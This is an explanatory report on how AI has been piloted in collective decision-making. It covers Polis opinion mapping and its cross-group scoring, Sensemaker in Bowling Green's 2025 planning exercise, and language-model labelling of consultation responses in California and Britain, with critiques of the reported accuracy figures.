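# What real-world pilots of AI in collective decisions have shown so far

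## The ways AI takes part in group decisions

AI-assisted group decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence to help many people settle a shared question, such as how a city should spend its money or what a law should contain. Much of the recent work uses language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read, summarise and write it. Governments, civic groups and researchers have tried these tools. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, drew on 50 cases from 22 countries in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* and found that governments mostly adopt the tools ad hoc or through pilots.

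### Assemblies, budgets and platforms

In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot to mirror a population hear evidence, discuss a public question and make recommendations. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Citizens’ Assemblies* (McKinney, 2024) divides an assembly into recruitment and planning, learning, deliberation, decision-making and follow-up. The OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* describes a two-stage lottery as best practice. The authority sends between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to a random sample, and the organisers then draw a second sample from those who accept, matching the population on traits such as age, gender, location and social background. This reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because people can decline the invitation and those who accept may differ from those who don't.

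In participatory budgeting, an authority usually sets aside part of a public budget, and residents propose projects and vote on which ones to fund. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. The OECD reports more than 11,000 instances, including one in Paris that allocates up to 100 million euros a year. Anyone in the area can normally join, so participants select themselves, and open calls of this kind attract a disproportionate share of older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban people.

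A deliberation platform is software that lets people exchange views on a shared question and combines the results. On Polis, an open-source example, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software then maps opinion by grouping people who vote alike and identifying the statements that unite or divide the groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues that this design is limited because votes on separate statements capture little of the reasoning that people put into words. Other platforms host longer proposals and comment threads, which contain this reasoning, but somebody has to read them to find it.

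The most obvious reason to bring AI into these processes is to save money. *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?*, a guide from the British participation charity Involve, gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for an assembly of 50 to 250 people. Assemblies also take up members' time. On average, one brings together 90 people for 18.8 days, according to OECD figures in *Citizens’ Assemblies*, an explainer from the European non-profit law centre ECNL. That is nearly 1,700 person-days for one set of recommendations. Open consultations take less of each participant's time but far more staff time. A British government consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months on average, and the government runs about 600 consultations a year, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*.

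Participants have limited attention too. Someone who opens a platform with thousands of proposals will read a few and may well post a duplicate. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" in which equality between participants, mass inclusion and serious deliberation conflict with one another. A referendum offers equality and inclusion but little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly allows equal participants to deliberate but includes very few people. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, calls the tension between scale and quality the central problem that AI promises to address, "with varying degrees of credibility".

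Some practitioners doubt that speed is the right goal. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that assemblies also give people practice in reasoning, listening and reaching a shared judgement, and that a tool that does this work for them defeats part of the purpose. They welcome live translation because it lets members answer one another directly, but they object to feeding transcripts to a language model and handing the summary back to the group as "what you said". Officials may also ignore the result, and the OECD reports broad agreement in the literature that AI cannot repair this weak link between participation and policy.

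### Four roles for AI

The OECD lists nine possible uses of AI in group decisions, McKinney lists eleven, and *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists five: moderation, translation, summarising, writing help and facilitation. A shorter division, based on how far a model can shape the outcome, is more useful for judging trials. It has four roles, ordered from least influence to most: analyst, moderator, drafter and representative. Translation and transcription can support any of these.

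When AI acts as an analyst, it works on what people have already said. It sorts comments by topic, groups people who vote alike or condenses transcripts. Every opinion in the material comes from a person, and an official who doubts the summary can check the originals. But few officials will reread 30,000 responses, so omissions can easily go unnoticed. Weinberg gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary tool might fold those 200 into a general heading on "community impact", or drop them.

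Moderation software works while people are still talking. It may hide abuse, prompt a quiet member to speak, put a follow-up question or, like the automated facilitator on Stanford's online deliberation platform, share out speaking time. Moderation has a deeper effect than analysis because it changes what people say. A later reader can still find a comment that was misfiled during analysis, but not a remark that somebody never got the chance to make.

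In drafting, an AI mediator takes in participants' opinions and proposes a group statement, a short text meant to express their shared position. The participants criticise it and the mediator revises it. The best-known such system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It generates many candidate statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and returns the winner of a simulated election. Participants can still reject the text, but they can also endorse a statement that does not represent their views, so endorsement is weaker evidence of a shared position than it seems. Tessler and colleagues warn that in large groups, a system built to maximise endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

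An AI representative gives opinions or votes on behalf of an absent person. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is attractive. A mediator still needs people to read, write and come back, so the size of the process is limited by their attention. Using representatives avoids this limit because they don't need people to do those things.

This order reflects how much influence each role makes possible, but individual cases can reverse it. A summary that a minister reads instead of the responses may matter more than a draft statement that an assembly rejects.

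Most public deployments, meaning uses in a process that an authority or organisation runs for its own purposes, limit AI to analysis or support work. Among the 50 cases that the OECD examined, the most common applications were "sense-making" (its term for analysing contributions), virtual assistants that answer questions about a process, and translation. Fully autonomous agents are rare, and the OECD describes the existing uses of agents in participation as "very limited". It found its cases through desk research and cautions that they do not represent all uses of AI in participation, so they support a rough ranking of uses but not exact shares.

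### Four grades of evidence

Reports that AI helped a group decide can rest on anything from a computer simulation to a change in the law. Simulations on old data are the furthest from a real decision, since no living person takes part. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used data from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers the same questions before and after studying and discussing them. The researchers built 498 agents from the survey records, had them debate in 83 groups of six, and compared their answers with the real panel's at three points. The agents matched neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later shifts, which is a good reason not to treat a simulated public as a forecast of a real one.

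Other simulations use invented people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing personas written by a language model. They randomly varied the agents' instructions to see which ones gave an agent more influence. No one could run that many discussions with human groups, but every reaction in the data is only a model's estimate of how a person would react.

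In experiments with recruited participants, real people consider a question that the researchers chose. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety: joining a discussion with agents, sending an agent in their place, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the plan alone. Each person tried all three, so the researchers could compare the procedures directly. But participants in this type of experiment don't have to live with the outcome, which may make them more willing to approve a budget.

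A field pilot is a limited trial with real participants and a real question, whether or not anyone must act on the answer. In March 2024, the European Committee of the Regions tried out DeliberAIde, a tool that transcribes and summarises discussions, at a workshop on involving citizens between elections. A pilot can show whether a tool works in an ordinary meeting room and on an ordinary schedule. But nobody can tell how much the tool contributed to the result unless a similar group works without it.

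The remaining grade is deployment with an official recipient. An identifiable authority receives the AI's output, so an observer can look for uptake, meaning a traceable effect on what that authority decides or does. In a simple case from 2024, the English city of Cambridge consulted residents on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods and used an AI tool on its participation platform to analyse their comments and produce a report.

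These grades measure how close each case is to a real decision, not how rigorous it is. An experiment can isolate a tool's effect far better than a deployment in which the topic, turnout and software all changed at once. The grades can also differ from the researchers' own labels. Low and colleagues call Habermolt, their website for AI representatives, a deployed platform because the public can use it, but it belongs with the field pilots because they run it themselves as a study.

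### Serving a group when its members disagree

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people want, but in practice "people" often means one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, attribute this to training. The standard data format has a single slot for the user, and training on human ratings usually reduces everyone's preferences to one score. An assistant that serves a committee has a different task, because an action that pleases some members will harm others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats this as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

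Alignment to a group is how well an AI system's conduct serves a group whose members disagree, judged by a stated standard. The definition needs the standard because different standards can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts.

| Option | Ratings | People who prefer it | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 2 | 5.6 | 5 |

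Majority choice gives M, by three to two. The utilitarian standard, which compares average ratings, also gives M, by 6 to 5.6. A standard based only on the worst-off member's rating, often called egalitarian or Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, gives C, by 5 to 0. The Nash standard, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the ratings. It also gives C, because the zeros reduce M's product to 0 while C's is 5,400. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues that optimises an AI system under utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash objectives. Better information about the five people would not settle which standard to use, since the example already assumes that we know their preferences perfectly.

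Yang and colleagues express the general problem as a weighted sum. Within rules about authority and confidentiality, the system should choose the action *a* that maximizes Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*), where *Uᵢ*(*a*) is the value of the action to member *i* and *wᵢ* is that member's weight. With equal weights, the system chooses M for the five people. If the two unhappy members each have weight *w* and the others have weight 1, M scores 30 and C scores 18 + 10*w*, so C wins once *w* exceeds 1.2. The formula doesn't determine the weights, and Yang and colleagues set them in advance in their tests. The tests therefore show whether a model follows a given rule, but not whether the rule is a good one.

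*Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites formal models in which no single objective can satisfy all stakeholders. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) notes that methods for maximising a group's welfare depend strongly on the welfare function their designers choose, and that parties may misreport their preferences to influence the result.

Misreporting could change the outcome of the five ratings. If the two people who gave C a 5 had written 7 instead, C's average would rise to 6.4 and it would beat M, although nobody had changed sides. Tessler and colleagues object that methods that add up strengths of preference assume one person's 10 means the same as another's, and reward overstatement. A majority vote between two options resists overstatement, but only because it ignores intensity. Someone who rates M at 10 and C at 9 counts as much as someone who rates them at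 10 and 0.

A standard can also apply to the procedure rather than the option it produces. McKinney would judge AI in assemblies by inclusiveness, popular control, considered judgement and transparency, and separately by efficiency and scalability. A mediator that found option C within seconds would be efficient but would fail on transparency if the five people could not see how it found that option.

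Somebody therefore has to choose the standard, and that choice is often built into the software, or into the training when a developer teaches a model principles gathered from the public. Researchers working on a forerunner of the Habermas Machine tried rules ranging from utilitarian to Rawlsian. The later machine combines predicted rankings using a ranked-choice method, which amounts to majority rule when there are only two options. If it predicted these five people's rankings correctly, it would return M.

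## Mapping opinion from votes on short statements

Polis's software gives the highest rank to statements that every cluster of like-minded voters supports, even if another statement has more supporters in total. The platform dates from 2012, and governments, political movements and newspapers have run conversations on it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) draws on data from 271 of these conversations and analyses 119 in detail. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements.

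### From votes to an opinion map

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a question and some starting statements, typically about 23. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but if they find a view missing, they can add a statement of up to 140 characters. Others then vote on it, either at once or after a moderator approves it.

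Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns votes into a map. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces the columns to the two dimensions that preserve the most variation. This gives each remaining participant a position on the map, where people who vote alike are close together.

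Another standard method, k-means clustering, divides the people on the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly. The map leaves out much of the variation in votes. In a 2015 Taiwanese conversation about Uber, its two dimensions captured only about 28%.

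Polis does not process language in any of these steps, and Small and colleagues point out that the same method would work on votes about pictures. A language model is involved only if someone adds one to sort the statements or write up the results. The Polis team explored this in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) and found that limits on how much text a model could take in at once considerably affected the quality of the results.

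### Scoring agreement across groups

Once it has the groups, Polis can rank statements by how well they do in all of them. For each statement it calculates

score = ∏ (*A_g* + 1) / (*N_g* + 2),

where the product runs over the groups, *A_g* is the number of people in group *g* who agree, and *N_g* is the number in that group who voted on the statement, including those who passed. Small and colleagues give this formula, and it matches the description in the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page of documentation from the non-profit that maintains Polis. The extra 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting as near certainty. Two agreements out of two give a group a value of 0.75, while 20 out of 20 give 0.95.

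Suppose a conversation has one group of 100 people and one of 20, and everybody votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 100 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall agreement | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 4 | 78% | 91/102 × 5/22 = 0.20 |
| Y | 70 | 14 | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

X has ten more supporters, but Y ranks higher because most people in both groups accept it. Polis's ranking method is close to the Nash standard, but it multiplies the agreement rates of groups instead of the ratings of individuals, so the group of 20 counts as much as the group of 100. The Computational Democracy Project presents this as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority", because even one small group that is united against a statement can keep it from ranking high.

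The ranking depends on how the software groups people. Suppose votes on other statements had led it to split the same 120 people into two groups of 60, with the supporters of X and Y spread evenly between them. X would then have 47 agreements in each group and score 0.60, while Y would have 42 in each and score 0.48. X would rank above Y even though nobody had changed their vote on either statement. Scores also depend on the number of groups, so they aren't comparable across conversations. A statement with 70% agreement in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups but 0.17 with five.

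The groups are less robust than they look on a map. Polis regroups people as votes arrive, starting each time from its previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events in the conversation. Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations without that history and got a different number of groups in 42 of them. Neither number is necessarily right, and the Computational Democracy Project accepts in its documentation on *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to find them. A headline that a town "splits into two camps" may partly reflect the software, which cannot choose fewer than two groups.

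*Community by Design* (2025) says the score captures "a crucial goal" but calls it "largely ad hoc", in contrast to methods with a firmer statistical basis. A randomised trial by Venkat (2024), cited by Gelauff, also provides some evidence against it. A nationally representative sample saw summaries from Polis and two other algorithms, and participants felt better represented by an algorithm based on social choice theory than by Polis.

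### Two exercises in Bowling Green

Bowling Green, a Kentucky city of about 76,000 people, has used Polis twice, in 2018 without a language model and in 2025 with one. The local newspaper and the American Assembly, an institute at Columbia University, ran the first as a field pilot. Voting lasted 11 days and was followed by a face-to-face town hall, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* (2018).

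The second was a deployment, although press reports often call it a pilot. Warren County, which expects to grow from 143,000 people to 233,000 by 2050, was preparing a 25-year plan. It asked anyone who lived, worked or spent time there what they wanted for the community over that period. Voting on the ideas ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that uses Google's Gemini language models, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and wrote summaries for the public report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*.

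| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,026 | 7,890 |
| Statements | 609 | 3,940 |
| Votes | 225,460 | 1,034,868 |
| Votes per participant | 111 | 131 |
| Votes per statement | 370 | 263 |
| Language model | None | Sensemaker |

Published participant counts for 2025 differ. The report gives 7,890, while Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* gives "7,700+", a minimum that is compatible with the report's count. The "nearly 4,000 online responses" in Tech Brew's *How a small Kentucky city used AI to help chart a course* (2025) evidently refers to ideas rather than people.

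The invitation covered the whole county, and the turnout of 7,890 was about 5.5% of the county's population, although several accounts equate it with one in ten Bowling Green residents. The 5.5% figure may be slightly too high, because Polis normally recognises participants by a browser cookie, so someone who votes on both a phone and a laptop can count twice.

Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that 2,370 ideas, or 60% of the total, had at least 80% agreement. Popular ideas included bringing in medical specialists, so residents would not have to travel to Nashville, and reusing empty shops. Marijuana legalisation, private schools and a proposed Dave & Buster's arcade were more divisive.

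Residents had voted before Sensemaker processed anything, so AI did not create this agreement. The 2018 exercise had a similar result, with only 2% to 3% of voters disagreeing with statements on better traffic flow or more competitive cable prices. Sam Ford, who helped run that exercise, saw big divides on only "a small number of issues".

Sensemaker can't explain the higher turnout either. Government Technology's *Bowling Green, Ky., Used AI to Drive Public Engagement* repeats a claim by Jigsaw that the AI pilot increased community input nearly 80-fold. That figure matches a comparison with the about 100 community leaders who had started the plan. Compared with 2018, participation rose about fourfold, and the later exercise ran three times as long. It also had the county's backing, advertising in nine languages, and volunteers who visited churches and mosques.

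### What Sensemaker added

The new tool was used after the vote, on more than six times as many statements as in 2018. Ford, who by 2025 ran the local firm organising the exercise, said in StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* that the tool was needed because the results become harder to make sense of as more people take part.

Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes which steps use a model and which use votes. The model reads the statements, proposes topics and subtopics, assigns each statement to one or more of them, and describes up to five themes in each subtopic. To find common ground and disagreement, ordinary code picks the statements with the clearest voting patterns, ignoring any with fewer than 20 votes. The model then summarises the selected statements, adding citations so that readers can check the original wording and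 votes. In April 2025, running the whole process on 1,000 statements cost less than a dollar.

The themes come from the text alone, so an idea can become prominent because many people submitted it, even if most voters rejected it. Officials can easily misread such counts. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, told Google Cloud that residents had submitted 330 ideas for entertainment venues and activities, more than for any other topic, and that such data could be very valuable for setting priorities. But the number of submissions doesn't measure how many people want those venues, and the arcade was one of the most disputed proposals.

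The 80% agreement figure has a different weakness. It is an overall rate, the kind of figure Polis's cross-group score was meant to correct. In the example with groups of 100 and 20, a statement with 98 agreements in the larger group and 4 in the smaller would reach 85% overall, even though four-fifths of the smaller group did not support it. The 80% figure therefore shows that most voters liked most ideas, but not that every opinion group did.

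Google's best-known claim is that the tool saved 28 days of work. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, local leaders estimated in a survey that the report had saved them an average of 28 days of sifting through comments by hand. Nobody did that manual work, and Jigsaw does not give the number of respondents or describe any timed comparison. At Polis's limit of 140 characters, 3,940 ideas come to at most about 550,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, which one person could read in a few days. Sorting and writing up the ideas would take longer, so 28 days is possible.

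The claim that 83% of residents had confidence in the result is harder to interpret because two sources report it differently. According to Google Cloud, 83% of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. In a case study on Apolitical, a network for public servants, 83% of participants believed the exercise would do so. Someone could easily be glad the county asked but have no opinion of the AI summary. Jigsaw confirms it surveyed participants and local leaders afterwards, but gives neither a sample size nor a response rate. If the respondents were participants, they had chosen first to join and then to answer, so they can't be taken to represent the county.

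Neither survey tested whether the summaries were accurate. The published checks come from Jigsaw, and no independent test of Sensemaker appears to be available. Jigsaw looked for invented content by hand and with automated graders, but its documentation gives no error rate. It also found that comments land in the same topics about 90% of the time when the tool is run again. At that rate, about 390 of Bowling Green's ideas would change topic between runs. This test measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a tool can repeat the same mistake. The citations help readers catch false claims but not omissions. Polygraph's report advises readers to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions.

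The comparison with 2018 shows only that Sensemaker made a much larger collection of statements readable within minutes and at little cost. Polis had already found the agreement, and a spreadsheet would have been enough to list the most popular ideas. The two exercises also differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the summaries improved anyone's understanding.

### How the results go wrong

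*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared each statement's ambiguity with the lower of two groups' agreement rates in four Polis datasets, and found either no correlation or a negative one. This is evidence against what critics often suspect, that vague statements win on Polis because everyone can read their own meaning into them. Wording clearly matters, though. In the Taiwanese conversation, opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

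A more serious problem is that people can agree with a statement without weighing trade-offs. "More medical specialists" is a clear enough request, but its supporters didn't have to name a price or give up something else. Woodruff and Carlson, in *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, note that some of Bowling Green's priorities conflict with one another and with what may be possible. Polis can't resolve such conflicts because people vote on each statement separately, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that it handles questions of priority poorly. High agreement is also normal on the platform. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement.

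The order of statements can also distort results. Early statements have more time to collect votes, and people who join early never see later ones unless they come back, which only about 8.5% do. Polis shows new statements more often to compensate, but this boost shrinks quickly as votes come in. In Bowling Green in 2025, the average participant voted on about 3% of the ideas, compared with 18% in 2018, so the choice of which ideas to show each person mattered more.

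That choice normally favours statements people agree with. Polis estimates the share of voters who agree with a statement, again adding 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the number of votes, and squares this estimate along with several other factors. After ten votes, the estimate is 11/12 for a statement everyone supports and 1/12 for one everyone rejects. If the two are otherwise equal, the software is (11/1)² = 121 times as likely to show the popular one next. Statements that many people skip also appear less often. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats skipping as a sign of unclear wording, but acknowledges a debate over whether people also skip expert opinions because the language is technical.

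Gelauff found that a bug had switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, so every statement had an equal chance of appearing. The bug may have affected the last days or weeks of voting in Bowling Green.

Moderators also influence what people can vote on. In the more open-ended conversations that Gelauff studied, moderators rejected about 45% of submitted statements, and Polis doesn't show participants what happened to theirs. Removing duplicates and abuse saves everyone time, but an organiser can also remove an awkward proposal before the vote, and it will be missing from the map and any summary.

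Organised voters could do more damage, because the cross-group score lets a small united group come close to vetoing a statement. Suppose 20 people join the earlier example, having agreed to support X and reject Y, and vote alike on enough other statements that the software treats them as a third group. Their votes multiply Y's score by 1/22, cutting it from 0.47 to 0.02, while X's score falls only from 0.20 to 0.19, so 20 people out of 140 reverse the ranking. The software cannot distinguish this bloc from a genuine minority with the same views, which is the kind of group the score is meant to protect.

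It's unclear how often this happens. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations over concerns about the integrity of the votes, but people who coordinate carefully may leave no obvious trace. Stricter identity checks would make fake participants harder to create, but they would put some people off and would not stop real residents from campaigning together. In 2025, Bowling Green's organisers protected participants' privacy by collecting no personal information and storing no demographic data, so nobody can use the published data to check whether the voters resembled the county.

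## Sorting written comments with language models

Most public consultations collect longer written answers that nobody votes on, unlike the exercises in Bowling Green. To report what thousands of people wrote, officials have to decide what each answer is about and count the answers on each subject. Language models can now do much of this work, and public bodies in California and Britain have described how they used them.

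### From comments to counts

Researchers call the traditional method thematic analysis. Someone reads a sample of the answers, notes the points that recur and groups them into a list of defined themes, known as a codebook. A team then reads the remaining answers and labels each one with every theme that appears in it. The final report shows how many answers fall under each theme, usually with quotations. Guidance cited in the British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) recommends building the codebook from 100 to 200 answers.

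A language model can take over the labelling with little change to the other steps. Staff put the theme definitions into a prompt, the model labels each answer, and people check some or all of the labels. It is less obvious whether the model should also propose the themes.

People who write the themes themselves know which decisions the authority has to make, but they usually work from a sample and can miss rare points. If 20 of 10,000 comments make a particular point, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of including none of them. A model can process all 10,000 comments, but it then has to merge thousands of points into a list short enough to use, and can lose rare points in the process.

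In Consult, a tool built by the British government's Incubator for AI, software proposes a list of themes, policy staff revise it, and a language model then labels the answers. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) examines its use in a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The staff liked that the list didn't start from their own expectations, but they still wanted to change it. For example, they split a theme about all "protected characteristics", the traits covered by British equality law, into a separate theme for each trait. The revisions took several rounds and never got easier, and the evaluators concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. Afterwards, the staff thought they should have changed the original themes less.

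The Department for Transport tested how well its tool, CAT, proposes themes. People had identified 165 themes in the answers to 11 questions, and CAT found 124 of them (75%) without help. About half of the themes it proposed matched none that people had identified. Some of these may have been real points that people had missed or thought minor, while others may have been invented. The test can't show which were which, because another language model decided which themes matched.

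### California's state employees

In 2025, California used Engaged California, a state programme for online public discussion, to ask state employees how to make government more efficient. Over 10 weeks, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes the analysis, including the parts that failed.

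While the engagement was open, staff asked a language model plain-language questions about the incoming comments, such as how often people mentioned training, and used the answers to form early hypotheses. The main analysis began after the engagement closed and originally aimed to rank the most popular solutions. The team wrote a prompt to extract the problems and solutions from each comment and planned to count how often each solution came up.

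The team could not match the extracted ideas well enough to count them. Employees had written long answers full of context, feelings, acronyms and internal names, and many answers contained more than one idea. Suppose one person wants faster hiring and another wants to remove a particular approval step from hiring. A broad matching rule would count these as one solution with two supporters, while a narrow rule would count them as two solutions with one supporter each. Any ranking would have depended heavily on which rule the team chose, so the team was right to abandon the ranking.

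Instead, it organised the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Researchers sorted a random sample by hand and drew up the initial categories, which the model then applied to the rest. Data engineers compared the model's labels with the researchers', checked random samples, and looked for themes that overlapped or that the model had applied too often.

Most comments received four or fewer subthemes, but the model sometimes assigned all 65 to a single comment. Staff never established exactly why. They looked for what these comments had in common, made the theme names and definitions more descriptive, and added context to the prompt. They labelled the last difficult cases by hand.

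This error matters most for rare subthemes. Twenty such comments would barely change the count for a subtheme with 300 genuine mentions, but would raise the count for one with five mentions to about 25. The error is easy to find by counting the labels on each comment, though this check would miss a comment with one plausible but wrong label.

The Office's account lists these checks but gives no accuracy figure. It doesn't report how often the model agreed with the researchers, how many comments staff checked or how many had received all 65 labels. Staff did keep a record of the prompts and model versions, which would make a later audit possible.

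The results still included some ranking. *Engaged California Deliberative Democracy Survey Results*, from ACSS, an association of state supervisors, lists the 10 themes by how many of the 2,627 ideas fall under each, with recruitment, hiring and retention first. As in Bowling Green, these counts don't measure support.

The programme had first used a language model on comments about recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The state called this a pilot, but it was also a deployment. The first phase drew more than 1,300 comments on 10 topics, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Listening first*. Staff analysed them with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* explains that they tried several prompts and focused on answers that came up often across them. This makes the results less dependent on any one prompt, but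 it could discard a genuine point that appears under only one wording. Participants later cast 3,977 votes on policy options, the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* reports, so the choice of priorities did not rest on the model's summary alone.

In 2026, the state opened an engagement on AI to all Californians, and more than 2,700 took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The engagement combined surveys with live discussions among a smaller group. The state planned to select this group to reflect the California workforce. Government Technology describes the same two uses of AI as in the employee engagement: answering staff's questions about the comments and sorting the comments for the final report.

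### Testing Consult against human reviewers

Britain has published much more about accuracy. Its evaluations mostly use the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that a reviewer accepts, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the tool assigns labels A and B to an answer, and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators calculate this for each answer and take the average.

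Three of the evaluations, all on live consultations, report how closely the models agreed with reviewers. Makinson and colleagues had six reviewers in Scotland, with a single reviewer checking each answer. The second evaluation covered the Independent Water Commission's review of water regulation in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives its scores, and the Incubator for AI's *Insights* page gives the share of labels left unchanged. The largest, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions, used 125 reviewers and 87,738 answers about disability benefits and employment support. Two people reviewed each of 17,000 answers, and one person reviewed each of the rest.

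| Consultation | Responses | Labels left unchanged | F1, Consult and reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | Over 2,000 | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water regulation | Over 50,000 received | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers reviewed | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 |

A fourth evaluation covered a call for evidence on digital inclusion, which received 800 responses. The software helped staff find the main themes faster, but they still had to read every response to write the full report.

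The government concluded from the water evaluation that Consult was at least as accurate as people. It reported that the tool agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. Reviewers left Consult's sorting unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 55% and is still higher.

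Even the fairer comparison has a problem, at least in the benefits evaluation, because both reviewers saw Consult's labels before making their own decisions. If each reviewer independently accepts the labels for 73% of answers, both will accept them for only about 53% (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make identical corrections, they will agree with the tool more than with each other, whether its labels are good or bad. Reviewers may also accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. The typical review took 19 seconds, which is enough to read a short answer but leaves little time to look for missing themes.

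The Department for Transport avoided this problem in one of its two tests of CAT, which used 9,098 existing answers that people had labelled without seeing the tool's output. CAT scored 0.75 on that test. It scored 0.93 on the other, in which researchers corrected its labels on 720 answers from live consultations. The two tests used different questions and answers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of seeing the labels first, but 0.75 is the better guide to how closely CAT matches people who work independently. The department also compared CAT with pairs of people on some of the questions, and found that CAT generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

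Results can also vary a lot between sets of responses. The benefits evaluation separately tested responses collected through a campaign website. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with a single reviewer, it scored about 0.86. The evaluators considered this a marked improvement but did not isolate its cause.

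Campaigns also complicate the claim that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about water in around two hours for £240. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns. It considered 4,146 of these separately because they did not follow its questionnaire. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations. Consult therefore mostly saved staff from reading the public's answers, so the public had more to lose than these organisations if the software missed something.

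The Incubator for AI is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

### How a minority view disappears

In Weinberg's hypothetical transit consultation, 200 of 10,000 comments are about one immigrant neighbourhood. A labeller that never applied the label for these comments would be right about the other 9,800, and so 98% accurate, but it would miss all 200. Another labeller with the same accuracy could be far more useful.

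| Labeller | Found | Missed | Wrongly labelled | Accuracy | F1 for this theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 200 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Second | 150 | 50 | 150 | 98% | 0.60 |

The difference doesn't show up in accuracy because most comments don't mention any given theme, and those are easy to get right. CAT's results show the same effect. In the test where people worked independently, CAT agreed with them on 93% of all decisions about whether a theme was present, but its F1 score was only 0.75.

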